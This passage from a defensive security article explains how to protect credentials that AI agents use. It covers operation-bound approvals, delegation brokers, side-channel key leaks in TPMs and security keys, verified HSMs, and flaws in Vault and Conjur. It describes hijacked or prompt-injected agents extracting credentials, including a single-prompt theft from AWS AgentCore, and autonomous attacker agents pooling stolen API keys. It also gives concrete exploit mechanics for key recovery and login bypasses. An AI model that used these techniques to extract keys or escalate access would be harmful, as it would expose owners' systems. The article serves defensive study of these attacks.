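bind:  redeemer = custodian
       recipient = none
valid: expiry = 02:15
       multiplicity = 1
```

An approval's action specifies which credential to use and for what. Its binding identifies who may redeem the approval and, if the operation exports a credential, who will receive that credential. Its validity sets a deadline and the number of times the custodian may perform the operation.

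The payment then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent sends o to the custodian. The custodian generates a random number r, adds it to a list of unused numbers, and sends o and r to the authoriser's phone.
2. The phone displays o. If the person approves, they unlock their passkey, a private key protected by the device, with a fingerprint or PIN.
3. The passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)). In the same step, it produces a secret value from which the phone derives the key to the custodian's encrypted store.
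4. The phone sends o, r, the signature and the derived key to the custodian, encrypted so that nobody in between can read them.
5. The custodian removes r from its list, recomputes β and checks the signature. It also checks the deadline and the redeemer.
6. The custodian decrypts its store, sends the payment with the bank token and returns the bank's reply to the agent.

In the signed value, H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining strings. The label is fixed text that marks the signature as an approval under SUDP, so a signature made for another purpose can't pass as an approval. The random number r makes each approval different, even for two identical payments. H(o) ties the approval to every byte of the operation.

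Now suppose an attacker changes the account number to 77508850 after the person has approved the payment. The custodian receives the altered operation o' and computes

β' = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o')).

Because o' differs from o, its hash differs too, so β' is not the value that the passkey signed. The signature check fails and the custodian sends nothing to the bank. The attacker can't then submit the original approval, because the custodian removed r from its list before checking the signature and rejects any approval whose r is no longer there. The genuine payment now needs a new approval, so an attacker who can interfere with messages can delay payments but not redirect them.

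Even when an approval allows several uses, the custodian accepts the signed message only once. It then keeps its own record of the approval and counts the uses.

### Why the display must match the signature

If the agent proposes account 77508850 from the start and the person approves it, every check succeeds. The protection then depends on what the person sees. Yu and colleagues require the authoriser's device to display every field of o, using software that the attacker doesn't control. The Bybit signers relied on a website that the attackers had altered, so they produced valid signatures for a transaction they hadn't been shown.

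The phone and the custodian must also read the same bytes the same way. Suppose o contains the field `amount` twice, first as 480 and then as 48,000. If the phone displays the first value and the custodian uses the second, both compute the same hash and the signature is valid, but the bank sends €48,000. Yu and colleagues therefore require a canonical encoding, in which each operation can be written only one way.

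The signed operation must contain everything that affects the result. Otherwise, the agent could add an "urgent" flag or a second payee after approval, and the signature wouldn't cover the addition. Large content, such as a software release, can be included as a hash so that nobody can replace it after approval, but someone has to examine the file itself on a trusted machine before approving it.

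### What Yu and colleagues proved and measured

Yu and colleagues prove the three properties against misuse, and the one against extraction through the agent, for an attacker who controls both the agent and the network. The attacker's chance of getting the custodian to accept an operation nobody approved, accept the same r twice or exceed an approval's limits is at most

N·ε_sig + ε_cr + q²/2^λ.

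N is the number of passkeys, ε_sig the chance of forging a signature and ε_cr the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The attacker makes q requests, and each random number r is λ bits long. The last term accounts for the custodian generating the same r twice. If r is 128 bits long and the attacker makes about a billion requests, this term is roughly 1 in 3 × 10²⁰.

The proof assumes that the passkey's hardware is sound, the display is faithful, the encoding is unambiguous and nobody has altered the custodian's list of unused numbers. It concerns only whether the custodian performs what the authoriser approved, so it still holds if the authoriser approves everything the attacker asks for. Yu and colleagues wrote the proofs by hand and leave checking them by computer for later.

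SUDP also protects the custodian's stored data, because the key to that data comes from the passkey and the custodian doesn't keep the key on disk. Forward secrecy also depends on the outside service, here the bank, which has to cancel each old token when it issues a new one.

The protocol alone can't protect the custodian's working memory. To perform an operation, the custodian decrypts its whole store, and anyone who reads its memory at that moment gets every credential, including those the operation doesn't need. Erasing the memory quickly shortens this exposure but doesn't eliminate it. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend running the custodian in a TEE or similar hardware, but SUDP is then vulnerable to that hardware's weaknesses.

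In tests on one machine, a request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct request with a token. When an existing approval covered repeated requests, each took 0.52 milliseconds. The researchers used a software imitation of a passkey, so these figures leave out the time a person needs to read the screen and respond, which in practice will be thousands of times longer than the computation.

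Yu and colleagues also rated nine other systems and an ordinary bearer token against their seven properties. None fully achieved operation binding, but two achieved it partly. The researchers wrote the criteria themselves and relied on public documentation, so the ratings are better evidence of what those systems are meant to do than of how secure they are.

### A broker for chains of agents

Under SUDP, a person approves an operation or a rule. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for the security vendor VotalAI, built a broker that instead limits what each agent in a chain can pass to the next. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes.

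A person gives the main agent a token for a task. When the main agent delegates part of the task to a second agent, the broker issues a new token that allows only that part, expires soon and works only with the second agent's identity. The broker checks every tool call against the token, without consulting a model, and records the chain of agents behind the call. Cancelling a token also cancels all the tokens derived from it. A prototype of this system is about 160 lines of Python.

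Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a simple system in which all the agents share one broad token and the model decides what is allowed. They tested four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that tried to gain extra permissions and a hijacked sub-agent. The broker blocked all of them, while the simple system blocked none.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct attacks on the broker's design | 0 of 11 succeeded |
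| Random or altered tokens | 0 of 200,000 accepted |
| Actions open to a hijacked sub-agent with a shared token | 8,100 of 8,100 |
| Actions open to a hijacked sub-agent with the broker | 1.5 on average, over 2,000 random scenarios |
| Time to check one action | About 2.6 microseconds |
| Time to issue a narrower token | About 5.4 microseconds |

The forgery test could reveal a bug in how the broker reads tokens, but it provides little evidence about the cryptography, because guessing a valid HMAC is so unlikely that any correct program would reject all 200,000 forgeries. The average of 1.5 actions also follows directly from the design, since the researchers gave the sub-agents tasks of that size. It is more useful to know that this number doesn't grow when a company adds tools, whereas a shared token gives access to each new one.

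Another test confirmed that a stolen token works if the thief can also present the victim's identity. The broker is therefore only as secure as its method of identifying agents. The tests used no live model, and the code is not public.

The prototype treats an action as a pair of a tool and a resource, such as the payment tool and the claims account. If a sub-agent's task is to pay one claimant, a token restricted only to that pair would still let it pay someone else. To prevent this, the owner would need to add the payee and the amount to the token's restrictions, an approach close to operation binding.

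### What approvals cost

Operation binding is the strongest of these controls, but it takes up people's attention. If a coding agent needed approval for 300 operations a day, a person spending 20 seconds on each would spend 100 minutes approving them. People faced with that many requests tend to approve them without reading them. Rivas and colleagues consider blind signing highly likely and advise designers to plan for it. At Bybit, requiring three signatures didn't help when the signers all relied on the same website.

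An attacker can also try repeatedly. If an approver notices a harmful request with probability d, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − dᵏ,

provided that each decision is independent. For an approver who catches 95% of harmful requests, 20 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance. If the custodian suspends the agent after the first refusal, the attacker gets only one attempt and the chance stays at 5%. An owner should therefore treat a refusal as a possible sign of an attack and investigate before letting the agent continue.

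SUDP offers two ways to reduce the number of approvals. A person can approve a list of operations, such as all 40 of the night's payments, with one signature, though they might check only the total. Or they can give a standing grant, which allows unlimited uses within a fixed scope until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for frequent, low-risk operations and single-use approvals for more powerful ones.

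A standing grant still binds the custodian to what the person signed, but that is now a general rule, so the custodian accepts any request that fits it, including one from a hijacked agent. The risk of such a rule can also be hard to judge. Prins warned after the DigiNotar attack that someone who can read a victim's email can reset the passwords of the victim's other accounts, yet Yu and colleagues give reading an inbox as an example of a low-risk operation. To prevent such resets, a grant to read the inbox should exclude password-reset messages, or the agent should use a separate mailbox that doesn't receive them.

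A person can carefully approve a single operation and still cause harm. If a claimant forges a medical letter, the agent may propose a payment with the right name, amount and account. The person approves it, the custodian performs exactly that operation, and the fraud succeeds. Yu and colleagues accept this limit, since SUDP enforces the person's decision without checking whether it is right. To catch the fraud, the approver has to check the letter with the doctor. They have time for that only if the system doesn't also ask them to approve hundreds of harmless requests.

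## Key leakage through the permitted operations

Even if a person approves every signature, the device must use the private key to compute it. The caller can measure how long this takes and read any error message, and someone next to the device can record its power consumption or electromagnetic signal. These side channels can reveal parts of the key. An attacker who collects enough parts can recover the whole key without making a request the custodian forbids.

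### From a leaked nonce to the private key

ECDSA, the usual signature scheme for elliptic-curve keys, shows how little has to leak. The private key d is a number smaller than n, a fixed prime of 256 bits. To sign a message with the hash h, the device chooses a random number k, the nonce, which it must keep secret and never use again. It multiplies a fixed point on the curve by k, takes a number r from the coordinates of the result, and computes

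s = k⁻¹(h + d·r) mod n.

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that leaves the remainder 1 when multiplied by k. The signature is the pair (r, s). An attacker who has it and knows the message lacks only d and k, and anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

For example, let n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, h = 12 and r = 9. The device then computes s = 15. An attacker who knows k calculates 15 × 5 − 12 = 63 and divides by 9 to get the private key, 7.

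Devices rarely leak a whole nonce, but a few bits from each of many nonces can be enough. Every signature gives the attacker one more equation and one more unknown nonce, so the equations alone never determine d. Suppose, however, that the attacker has t signatures whose nonces all begin with b zero bits. Any guess at d implies a particular nonce for each signature. If the guess is wrong, the implied nonces look random, and the chance that all of them begin with b zeros is 2⁻ᵇᵗ. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so roughly 2²⁵⁶⁻ᵇᵗ wrong ones would pass this test. The attacker therefore needs at least about

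t = 256/b

signatures to single out the right key.

Nobody can test all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Finding the private key d from partial information about the nonces is called the hidden number problem, and Boneh and Venkatesan showed in 1996 how to solve it efficiently. The signature equations describe a lattice, a regular grid of points with as many dimensions as there are signatures, plus one or two. Because all the nonces are small, the point that encodes them lies unusually close to the origin, and standard algorithms can find it.

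Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, came close to the theoretical minimum when they attacked a TPM made by Intel:

| Zero bits at the start of each nonce | Minimum (256/b) | Signatures used | Signatures requested to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 78 | About 1,250 |
| 8 | 32 | 35 | About 9,000 |
| 12 | 22 | 23 | About 94,000 |

With 78 signatures, the attack recovered the key in 92% of attempts, and in the other two cases it always succeeded. The numbers in the last column are much larger because the device chooses its nonces at random, and only one in 2ᵇ begins with b zeros. The attack was fastest with four known bits per nonce, even though that gives the least information per signature.

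### TPM-Fail

The attacker needs a way to tell which nonces begin with zeros. Moghimi and colleagues found one by timing the TPMs in ordinary computers. Intel's TPM is firmware that runs on a small processor in the chipset. When it multiplied the curve point by the nonce k, it skipped any zeros at the start of k, four bits at a time. A signature took roughly 130 milliseconds, and each skipped group shortened that by about one millisecond. A separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics skipped the zeros one at a time. The researchers kept only the fastest signatures.

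| Attacker's position | TPM | Signatures requested | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the machine | Intel | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator of the machine | STMicroelectronics | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user of the machine | Intel | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Client on the same local network | Intel, in a VPN server | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

A hijacked coding agent would normally run without administrator rights. It would measure timing less precisely than an administrator and need about 12 times as many signatures, but it would still recover the key in under 20 minutes. The network attack targeted a VPN server that used its TPM to prove its identity to each client. The researchers' client repeatedly connected, timed the server's reply and disconnected. With the recovered key, it could have impersonated the server. Only one switch separated the two machines,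 and a busier network would make the attack slower or less reliable.

The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at FIPS 140-2 Level 2 and at EAL4+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test products against a published list of requirements. The list for TPMs explicitly includes resistance to timing attacks, so the Common Criteria certificate covered this type of attack.

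Variations in signing time don't always expose a key. Intel's TPM and one from Nuvoton took different times to make RSA signatures with different keys, but Moghimi and colleagues concluded that this revealed too little to reconstruct a key. ECDSA signing times on an Infineon TPM also varied, in a pattern the researchers couldn't exploit.

The usual fix is constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret values are. With this fix, the TPM would process all 256 bits of the nonce, including any zeros at the start. Intel had been using an outdated version of its own cryptographic library. It learned of the problem on 1 February 2019 and released new firmware on 12 November. STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected chip, which the researchers tested in September and could not break. An operating system can also hold each TPM response until a fixed time after the request. This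 may stop attacks by ordinary users or remote clients, but an administrator can remove the delay.

### EUCLEAK

The Infineon TPM that passed those tests was an SLB 9670. Almost five years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) listed the same model among the products affected by a different leak.

Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose number and length depend on the input. To hide the nonce k, the chip first multiplied it by a random 32-bit mask. But Roche could follow the divisions in the chip's electromagnetic signal and reconstruct the masked nonce. A 32-bit mask has only about four billion possible values, so a computer could quickly find the right one and recover the nonce, and from it the private key.

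He demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5Ci, a security key that people plug into a computer to log in to websites. He recorded 200 signatures made with a private key he didn't know and selected six of the recordings. Five of the six were each enough on their own to recover the key, an average of one success per 40 signatures recorded.

The attacker needs physical access to the device. Roche opened the plastic case and held a probe over the chip. The equipment costs about €10,000 with an oscilloscope that he thinks would have been good enough, though he used a more expensive one for the YubiKey. Recording takes a few minutes. He estimates that an attacker would need the device for less than an hour, including the time to close the case so that the owner notices nothing, but he didn't work out a reliable way to close it. The analysis took him about 24 hours, mostly by hand. A security key holds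 a different private key for each website, and the attacker has to make a separate recording for each one.

Infineon's chips had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in 14 years with this flaw. Most of these evaluations used the highest of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability testing, and those of the TPMs used the level below. Roche completed the attack on only two products, the YubiKey and a smart card from Feitian, but he saw the same leak in a newer Infineon chip and similar signals in a TPM. He suspects that every Infineon security chip using the company's library is vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. According to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the flaw also affects the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM for servers, with firmware older than version 2.4.0.

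Infineon fixed the leak by making the mask as long as the nonce, so that an attacker can no longer search through all the masks. It had a working version in July 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already switched to its own library in May with firmware 5.7, and Roche found no sign of the leak in the new devices. But YubiKeys already sold can't receive firmware updates, and neither can most products that contain the chips.

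Roche still advises people to keep using an affected security key, because logging in without one exposes them to phishing, a far more common attack. Websites can also limit the damage by checking the running count of signatures that each security key includes in its answer. If a thief uses a copy and the owner then logs in with the original, the website may receive a count no higher than the last one, and it can lock the account.

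*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how, after the repair, the security company NCC Group took up a request to reproduce the flaw.

### Error messages when importing a key

A device can also leak a key by reporting whether a command succeeded. *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks On Cryptographic Hardware* (Steel, Bardou and colleagues, 2012) describes an attack on the PKCS#11 command that imports a wrapped key. The caller submits a key encrypted with the device's public RSA key and gets back only a handle to the imported key.

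Many devices required the key to be in a format called PKCS#1 v1.5, which adds fixed bytes and random filler before encryption. If the fixed bytes are missing after decryption, the device reports an error. Raw RSA preserves multiplication, as the forged signature on 6 showed earlier, so an attacker can alter the encrypted key to multiply the hidden value by a known number. If the device accepts the altered version, the result must begin with the fixed bytes, which narrows the range of possible original values. After thousands of such responses, only one possible value remains.

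Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so a 128-bit key needs at least about 128 answers. In practice the attack needs many more, because devices reject most altered versions and a rejection reveals very little. Bleichenbacher, who published the original method in 1998, estimated that it would take about a million messages. Steel and colleagues reduced this to a median of about 15,000. According to eWeek, the median was 3,800 on the worst devices, and the vulnerable products include electronic identity cards, smart cards and USB tokens. The Register (2012) reports that the attack took 22 minutes on a Siemens device and 89 minutes on one from Gemalto.

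The attacker needs a connection to the device and permission to import keys, which usually means knowing the PIN. Someone with the PIN can already use the device, but the attack also reveals the imported key, which the import command is supposed to keep inside. RSA, whose SecurID 800 token was among the devices, told The Register that the research did not demonstrate "a new or useful attack" on it, and eWeek notes that the attack reveals neither the token's private key nor the seeds of its one-time passwords. In the insurance job, a hijacked agent that could only use P3 through a handle would still obtain P3 itself, and could go on decrypting bank details elsewhere after losing its access. Unlike the wrap-and-decrypt attack, this one does not require a key with conflicting permissions.

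Steel and colleagues hoped their results would help remove PKCS#1 v1.5 padding from the standards. A newer format, OAEP, makes it practically impossible to alter an encrypted key and still have the device accept it. The device must also return the same error after the same delay for every kind of failure, or the attacker can learn from the differences.

### Proving that a device reveals nothing more

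The certified devices above had passed laboratory tests, but testers can check only for the leaks they think of. Source code review can miss leaks too, because some depend on the processor. On the ARM Cortex-M3, a common small processor, multiplication can take longer for some numbers than for others, so code may leak a secret through its running time even if it runs the same steps whatever the secret is.

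*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents a system called Knox. A developer writes a short specification of what the HSM should do, and a computer checks a proof that the finished device, hardware and software together, reveals nothing through its digital connections beyond what the specification allows.

The specification for a signing device is a small program with two commands. One loads the keys and the other returns a signature, and neither returns a key. The proof compares two situations. In the real one, an attacker is connected to the device and can set every input wire and read every output wire at every tick of its clock. In the ideal one, the attacker is instead connected to an emulator, a program that produces signals for the same wires but has no access to the keys. The emulator can only send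 commands to the specification and receive the responses, as any caller could.

In both situations the attacker can also issue ordinary commands. With the real device these go through a driver, which translates a command into signals on the wires. If M is the device and S the specification, the developer must show that some emulator exists for which every attacker A gets the same results:

A(driver(M), M) = A(S, emulator(S)).

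If a device satisfies information-preserving refinement, someone without the keys could have produced everything on its wires from the permitted responses, so observing the wires gives no more information about the keys than those responses do.

Intel's vulnerable TPM would fail this test because it returned signatures about a millisecond sooner when the nonce began with four zero bits. The emulator gets the finished signature from the specification but can't determine from it how the nonce began, so it couldn't reproduce the timing difference. An attacker who measured response times could distinguish the TPM from the emulator, so no valid proof could exist.

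Athalye and colleagues verified three devices with Knox. The specification for one, which generated one-time login codes, was 10 lines long, excluding the definition of the algorithm that produced the codes. But Knox compared the specification directly with the circuit, and the two differed too much for this to work with public-key cryptography such as ECDSA.

Its successor, Parfait, breaks the proof from specification to circuit into steps. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) describes the device at five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, the same program in C, the assembly code, and the complete circuit with its software. It proves that each level reveals no more than the one above it, and that these guarantees combine, so the circuit reveals no more than the specification.

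They verified four HSMs by running two applications, an ECDSA signer and a password hasher, on two simple processors.

| | ECDSA signer | Password hasher |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 40 lines | 30 lines |
| Driver | 100 lines | 100 lines |
| Software | 2,300 lines | 1,000 lines |
| Hardware description, Ibex processor | 13,500 lines | 13,500 lines |
| Hardware description, PicoRV32 processor | 3,000 lines | 3,000 lines |
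| Computing time to check the hardware proof | 80 to 100 hours | 6 to 8 minutes |

An auditor of the ECDSA signer can read 140 lines instead of nearly 16,000. A developer moved the applications to the second processor in two hours, with 10 new lines of proof.

The proof also required changes to the code. ECDSA can fail for several reasons, such as an invalid nonce, but the specification has only one response for failure, so the device can't reveal the reason, even by stopping early. It always computes a complete signature and blanks out the result at the end if any check failed.

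The verified signer on the Ibex processor is slow, making 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 13.7 for the YubiHSM 2 and 12.5 for a similar product from Nitrokey. Most of the difference comes from the compiler, which has been proved correct but produces slower code. With an ordinary compiler, the same signer makes 8.1 signatures per second, but the proof no longer applies.

### What lies outside the proof

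Parfait's proof assumes an attacker who sees only digital signals, not electromagnetic radiation, power consumption or temperature, so it gives no assurance against a probe like Roche's. It would probably still have prevented EUCLEAK, because a signer whose inversion time varies would fail the proof, and the usual fix is to remove the variation. A device that always takes the same time could still have another physical leak.

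The proof also doesn't rule out attacks that the specification permits. If the specification lets one key both wrap and decrypt, a verified device is still vulnerable to the wrap-and-decrypt attack. Similarly, if the specification requires the device to accept PKCS#1 v1.5 keys and report whether each import succeeded, those reports give an attacker the information that Steel and colleagues needed. A proof would rule out leaks beyond the specification, such as a second kind of error, but not the attack itself.

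An auditor has to trust the driver, the specification, the compilers and the proof-checking programs. The final link between the separate proofs is an argument on paper that no program has checked.

The method is also limited to simple processors. Some large HSMs use Intel or AMD processors that reorder instructions to run faster, and Athalye and colleagues write that verifying those would require new ideas. Their signer computes each nonce from a secret key and a counter instead of using a random number generator, because the specification has to determine every response exactly. Zhao (2024) extended the definition to HSMs that contain a hardware random number generator, as many commercial ones do.

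### Limiting the number of signatures

An owner who can't get a verified device can limit how much an attacker observes. A quota on signatures helps if the leak is small, but it has to cover the whole life of the key, because an attacker can keep the signatures collected before a quota resets. If a custodian with Intel's flawed TPM allows 100 signatures a day, an attacker with administrator rights will have the 1,248 they need in 13 days.

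If the owner instead replaces the key after 500 signatures, about 31 of them will have nonces that begin with four zero bits. This attack needs at least 64, so it fails. A publisher who signs five releases a day would need a new key every 100 days, which is manageable. The VPN server in the TPM-Fail experiment could answer 139 connections a minute, so it would need a new key in less than four minutes.

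The owner also has to choose the limit without knowing how large the leak is. A limit of 500 signatures is safe against Intel's flaw, but if a device revealed 16 bits of every nonce, an attacker could recover its key from as few as 16 signatures.

When one signature reveals the whole nonce, 256/b is 1, so even a quota of one signature is too high. EUCLEAK came close to this, since one good recording was enough. One faulty RSA signature was also enough in the StackWarp attack on AMD processors in 2026. Requiring a person to approve each signature doesn't help, because an attacker with a probe can record a signature that the owner requested and approved, and the log will contain only that legitimate request. If an affected device has been out of its owner's hands, the owner therefore has to replace its keys without waiting for evidence that someone copied them.

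## Attacks on the custodian and on the login to it

An attacker who can't find a leak in a device can try to log in to the custodian as one of its callers, or take over the software that runs it. When a company moves its credentials from a hundred programs into one custodian, an attacker can no longer copy them from those programs, but a single break-in may expose them all.

### The first credential

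A caller has to prove its identity before the custodian will act for it, and whatever it uses as proof is another credential an attacker can steal. Keeping that credential in a second custodian doesn't help, because the caller then needs a login for the second one. Engineers call this the first-credential problem, or "secret zero".

The simplest way to let a caller log in to the custodian is to store a token or client secret where the caller can read it, as in the Key Vault intrusion. Microsoft traced another attack on an Azure customer to two applications' logins, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*. The attacker used one of them to attempt more than 150 operations in 35 minutes, deleting storage accounts and a Key Vault and collecting storage keys. The client secret for one of the logins had appeared in a public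 GitHub issue, although Microsoft couldn't confirm that the attacker got in that way.

A cloud platform can instead confirm the identity of the programs it runs, as Azure does with managed identities. On AWS, a program requests temporary credentials from a metadata service that normally only programs on the same machine can reach. A hijacked agent on that machine can make the same request. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes how Zenity Labs obtained an agent's credentials from AWS's AgentCore service with a single prompt. Because the agent had broad default permissions, the credentials also gave access to other agents' code and stored conversations in the same account and region.

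By February 2026, AWS had moved AgentCore to a newer metadata service, IMDSv2, which requires a program to get a session token before it can request credentials. This stops an attacker who can only make an agent fetch a web address, but not one who can make it run commands. AWS took until September to fix the excessive permissions.

The platform also gives the identity to any code that runs in a particular place. In an intrusion that the security company Sysdig investigated, the attacker started with test credentials from public storage buckets, then gained greater permissions by inserting code into a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request. This took eight minutes, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026).

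SPIFFE, an open standard, gives programs identities that work across different clouds and a company's own servers. In its usual implementation, SPIRE, a background process on each machine uses the operating system to identify the connecting program and its user account. If these match a registered program, the process gives the program a short-lived certificate and private key under a name such as `spiffe://example.com/claims-payments`. The background process needs its own first credential, which can come from the cloud platform or a TPM. SPIFFE can distinguish the payment agent from another program on the same machine, but it can't detect whether someone has hijacked the agent.

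With a hardware-bound identity, the login key stays in a TPM or HSM and signs a fresh challenge from the custodian.

| Login | What a hijacked agent can copy | How long the copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Stored token | The token | Until it expires or someone cancels it |
| Cloud instance identity | Temporary credentials for the machine's role | Usually up to several hours |
| SPIFFE certificate | The certificate and its private key | Often about an hour |
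| Key in a TPM or HSM | Only the session token issued after login | Until the session ends |

The hardware-bound key protects best against extraction, especially if the custodian also ties the session to that key. But an attacker who still controls the agent can renew any of these logins and use all the agent's permissions.

### Fourteen flaws in two secret managers

The custodian's own login code can also have flaws. In August 2025, the start-up Cyata disclosed 14 vulnerabilities, nine in HashiCorp's Vault and five in Conjur, a secret manager from CyberArk. Cyata's *Vault Fault* gives them severity scores from 3.7 to 9.1 out of 10. Most arose because different parts of the software interpreted the same text differently.

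For example, Vault can pass passwords to a company directory for checking, and it locks an account after five failures. It counted failures separately for each exact spelling of the username, while most directories ignore capitals and surrounding spaces. Cyata calculated how many guesses this allowed against an 11-letter username, with up to about 1,000 spaces on either side:

1,000 × 1,000 × 2¹¹ × 5 ≈ 10 billion.

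At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need almost four months to use them all, so the server's speed became the limit instead of the lockout.

A similar mismatch let a Vault administrator become root, the role with unlimited permissions. Vault refused to assign a policy named `root` but accepted ` root` with a leading space, then removed the space when it applied the policy.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained |
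|---|---|---|
| Vault lockout bypass | A username | Practically unlimited password guesses |
| Vault second-factor bypass | A directory password and two particular settings | A login without the second factor |
| Vault certificate impersonation | The private key of one trusted certificate | Another machine's identity |
| Vault root escalation | An administrator's login | Root permissions |
| Vault code execution | Permission to configure audit logs, and a plugin directory | Control of the server |
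| Conjur login bypass | AWS login switched on | A login without any credential |
| Conjur code execution | The login bypass | Control of the server |

The certificate flaw matters most for a hijacked agent. When an owner configured Vault to trust one certificate, Vault checked the caller's public key but took the caller's name from the certificate the caller presented. An agent could make a certificate with its own key and another machine's name, and Vault would accept the name. Keeping the key in a TPM wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent only needed to use the key.

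An attacker with enough permissions could run code on the Vault server through its audit log. They could write a script into the log using a setting that adds text to each entry, save the log in the plugin folder, mark it as executable and have Vault run it. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) confirms that this required permission to configure audit logs in Vault's top-level namespace. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Vault Dedicated, doesn't give customers that permission, so they couldn't exploit the flaw there. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates the flaw important rather than critical for similar reasons, and MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via Plugin Catalog Abuse* (2025) recorded no known exploitation on the day of disclosure.

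Version 1.20.1 turned the text setting off by default and stopped Vault from saving logs in the plugin folder. Cyata says HashiCorp patched every issue before publication, but HashiCorp listed one low-risk flaw as disclosed and not yet fixed.

The Conjur attack was more serious because it started without a login. When a program logs in to Conjur with its AWS identity, it supplies a signed request, which Conjur sends to an AWS service for checking. AWS runs that service in several regions, and Conjur took the region's name from the caller. Cyata supplied a region ending in a question mark, which produced an address like this:

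```
https://sts.attacker.domain?.amazonaws.com
```

Everything after the question mark in a web address is a parameter, so Conjur contacted the attacker's server, which replied that the caller was genuine. Cyata used this false reply to log in as the policy object that owned a group of callers, and then created a machine identity with a name that Conjur would wrongly treat as a template. Cyata stored Ruby code as that identity's secret, and Conjur ran the code when it loaded the template. Apart from AWS login, the attack relied only on default settings.

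*Five new CVEs published for Cyberark Conjur OSS* (Tinkham, 2025) announced CyberArk's fixes in version 1.22.1 and rated two of the flaws critical. The commercial edition was fixed in versions 13.5.1 and 13.6.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-49827*. Cyata has a commercial interest because it sells identity security for AI agents, but the vendors' advisories confirm the flaws. In October 2025, HashiCorp reported another bypass of login by AWS identity, this time in Vault, caused by mishandled cache entries.

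### What an attached HSM would have protected

An owner can connect an HSM to Vault in two ways, which protect against different attacks. In the first, the HSM unwraps Vault's main encryption key at startup. This protects the secrets only if someone steals the disk. An attacker running code on the server could still read them all, because Vault decrypts them in ordinary memory.

In the second arrangement, Vault sends each operation to the HSM. HashiCorp's *Use 3rd party key management for private keys* explains that the HSM or cloud key service holding these managed keys also does the signing. A non-exportable key would therefore probably have stayed inside the HSM during Cyata's attack, although neither Cyata nor HashiCorp tested this. The attacker could still have requested signatures as Vault, and would have obtained passwords and API keys in both arrangements.

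### Stolen model keys that paid for more theft

An AI gateway holds a company's API keys for several model providers. CJ Moses of Amazon reported that attackers ran campaigns with ARTEX agents from 3 October to 5 November 2026. In the largest, agents searched the internet for exposed gateways such as LiteLLM, took their API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to pay for the model requests they needed for their next thefts, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

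Amazon learned this from decoys that imitated gateways. The agents' model requests to these decoys contained their working memory, including their instructions, targets and results. Amazon named hundreds of targets but warned that the agents hadn't necessarily broken into every one. It linked the campaigns to China-based groups with moderate confidence.

Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists simple ways in, such as default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files, along with known software flaws. Half of Amazon's newly installed AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours two years earlier, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). An owner therefore has to secure a gateway before connecting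 it to the internet.

Where the provider allows it, the owner can also make a stolen key less useful by restricting it to the gateway's internet address and setting a spending limit. In a separate case that Cloudflare investigated, a stolen token had no address restriction or rate limit, and the attackers made about 400 requests in one hour to copy databases. Cloudflare didn't confirm whether any of the requests succeeded.

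### Storm-0558

In 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a private key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group used it in May and June to forge tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It could make the tokens on its own computers without sending requests to Microsoft's signing system.

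The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage, so the old key was still valid two years later. It also worked on business and government mailboxes, because Microsoft's email software did not check that a token for such an account was signed with a business key.

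The board could not establish how or when Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft had suggested in September 2023 that a crash in 2021 left a copy of the key in a memory dump, that engineers moved the dump to a less protected network, and that the group later found it there. In March 2024, Microsoft acknowledged that it had never found a dump containing the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, and it no longer had logs that could show the theft. The board still concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

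Microsoft reported in September 2024 that its consumer and Entra ID services now generate, store and automatically replace their token-signing keys in Azure's managed HSMs. By April 2025, it had moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines and was moving the Entra ID one. A memory dump from a signing server should then no longer contain the private key.

### Backups, migration and people with access

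An attacker can also do great harm by destroying keys. Cyata found that an attacker in control of a Vault server that uses an HSM could make all the stored secrets permanently unreadable by deleting one file. Owners therefore need backups, but each backup creates another way for a key to leave the custodian.

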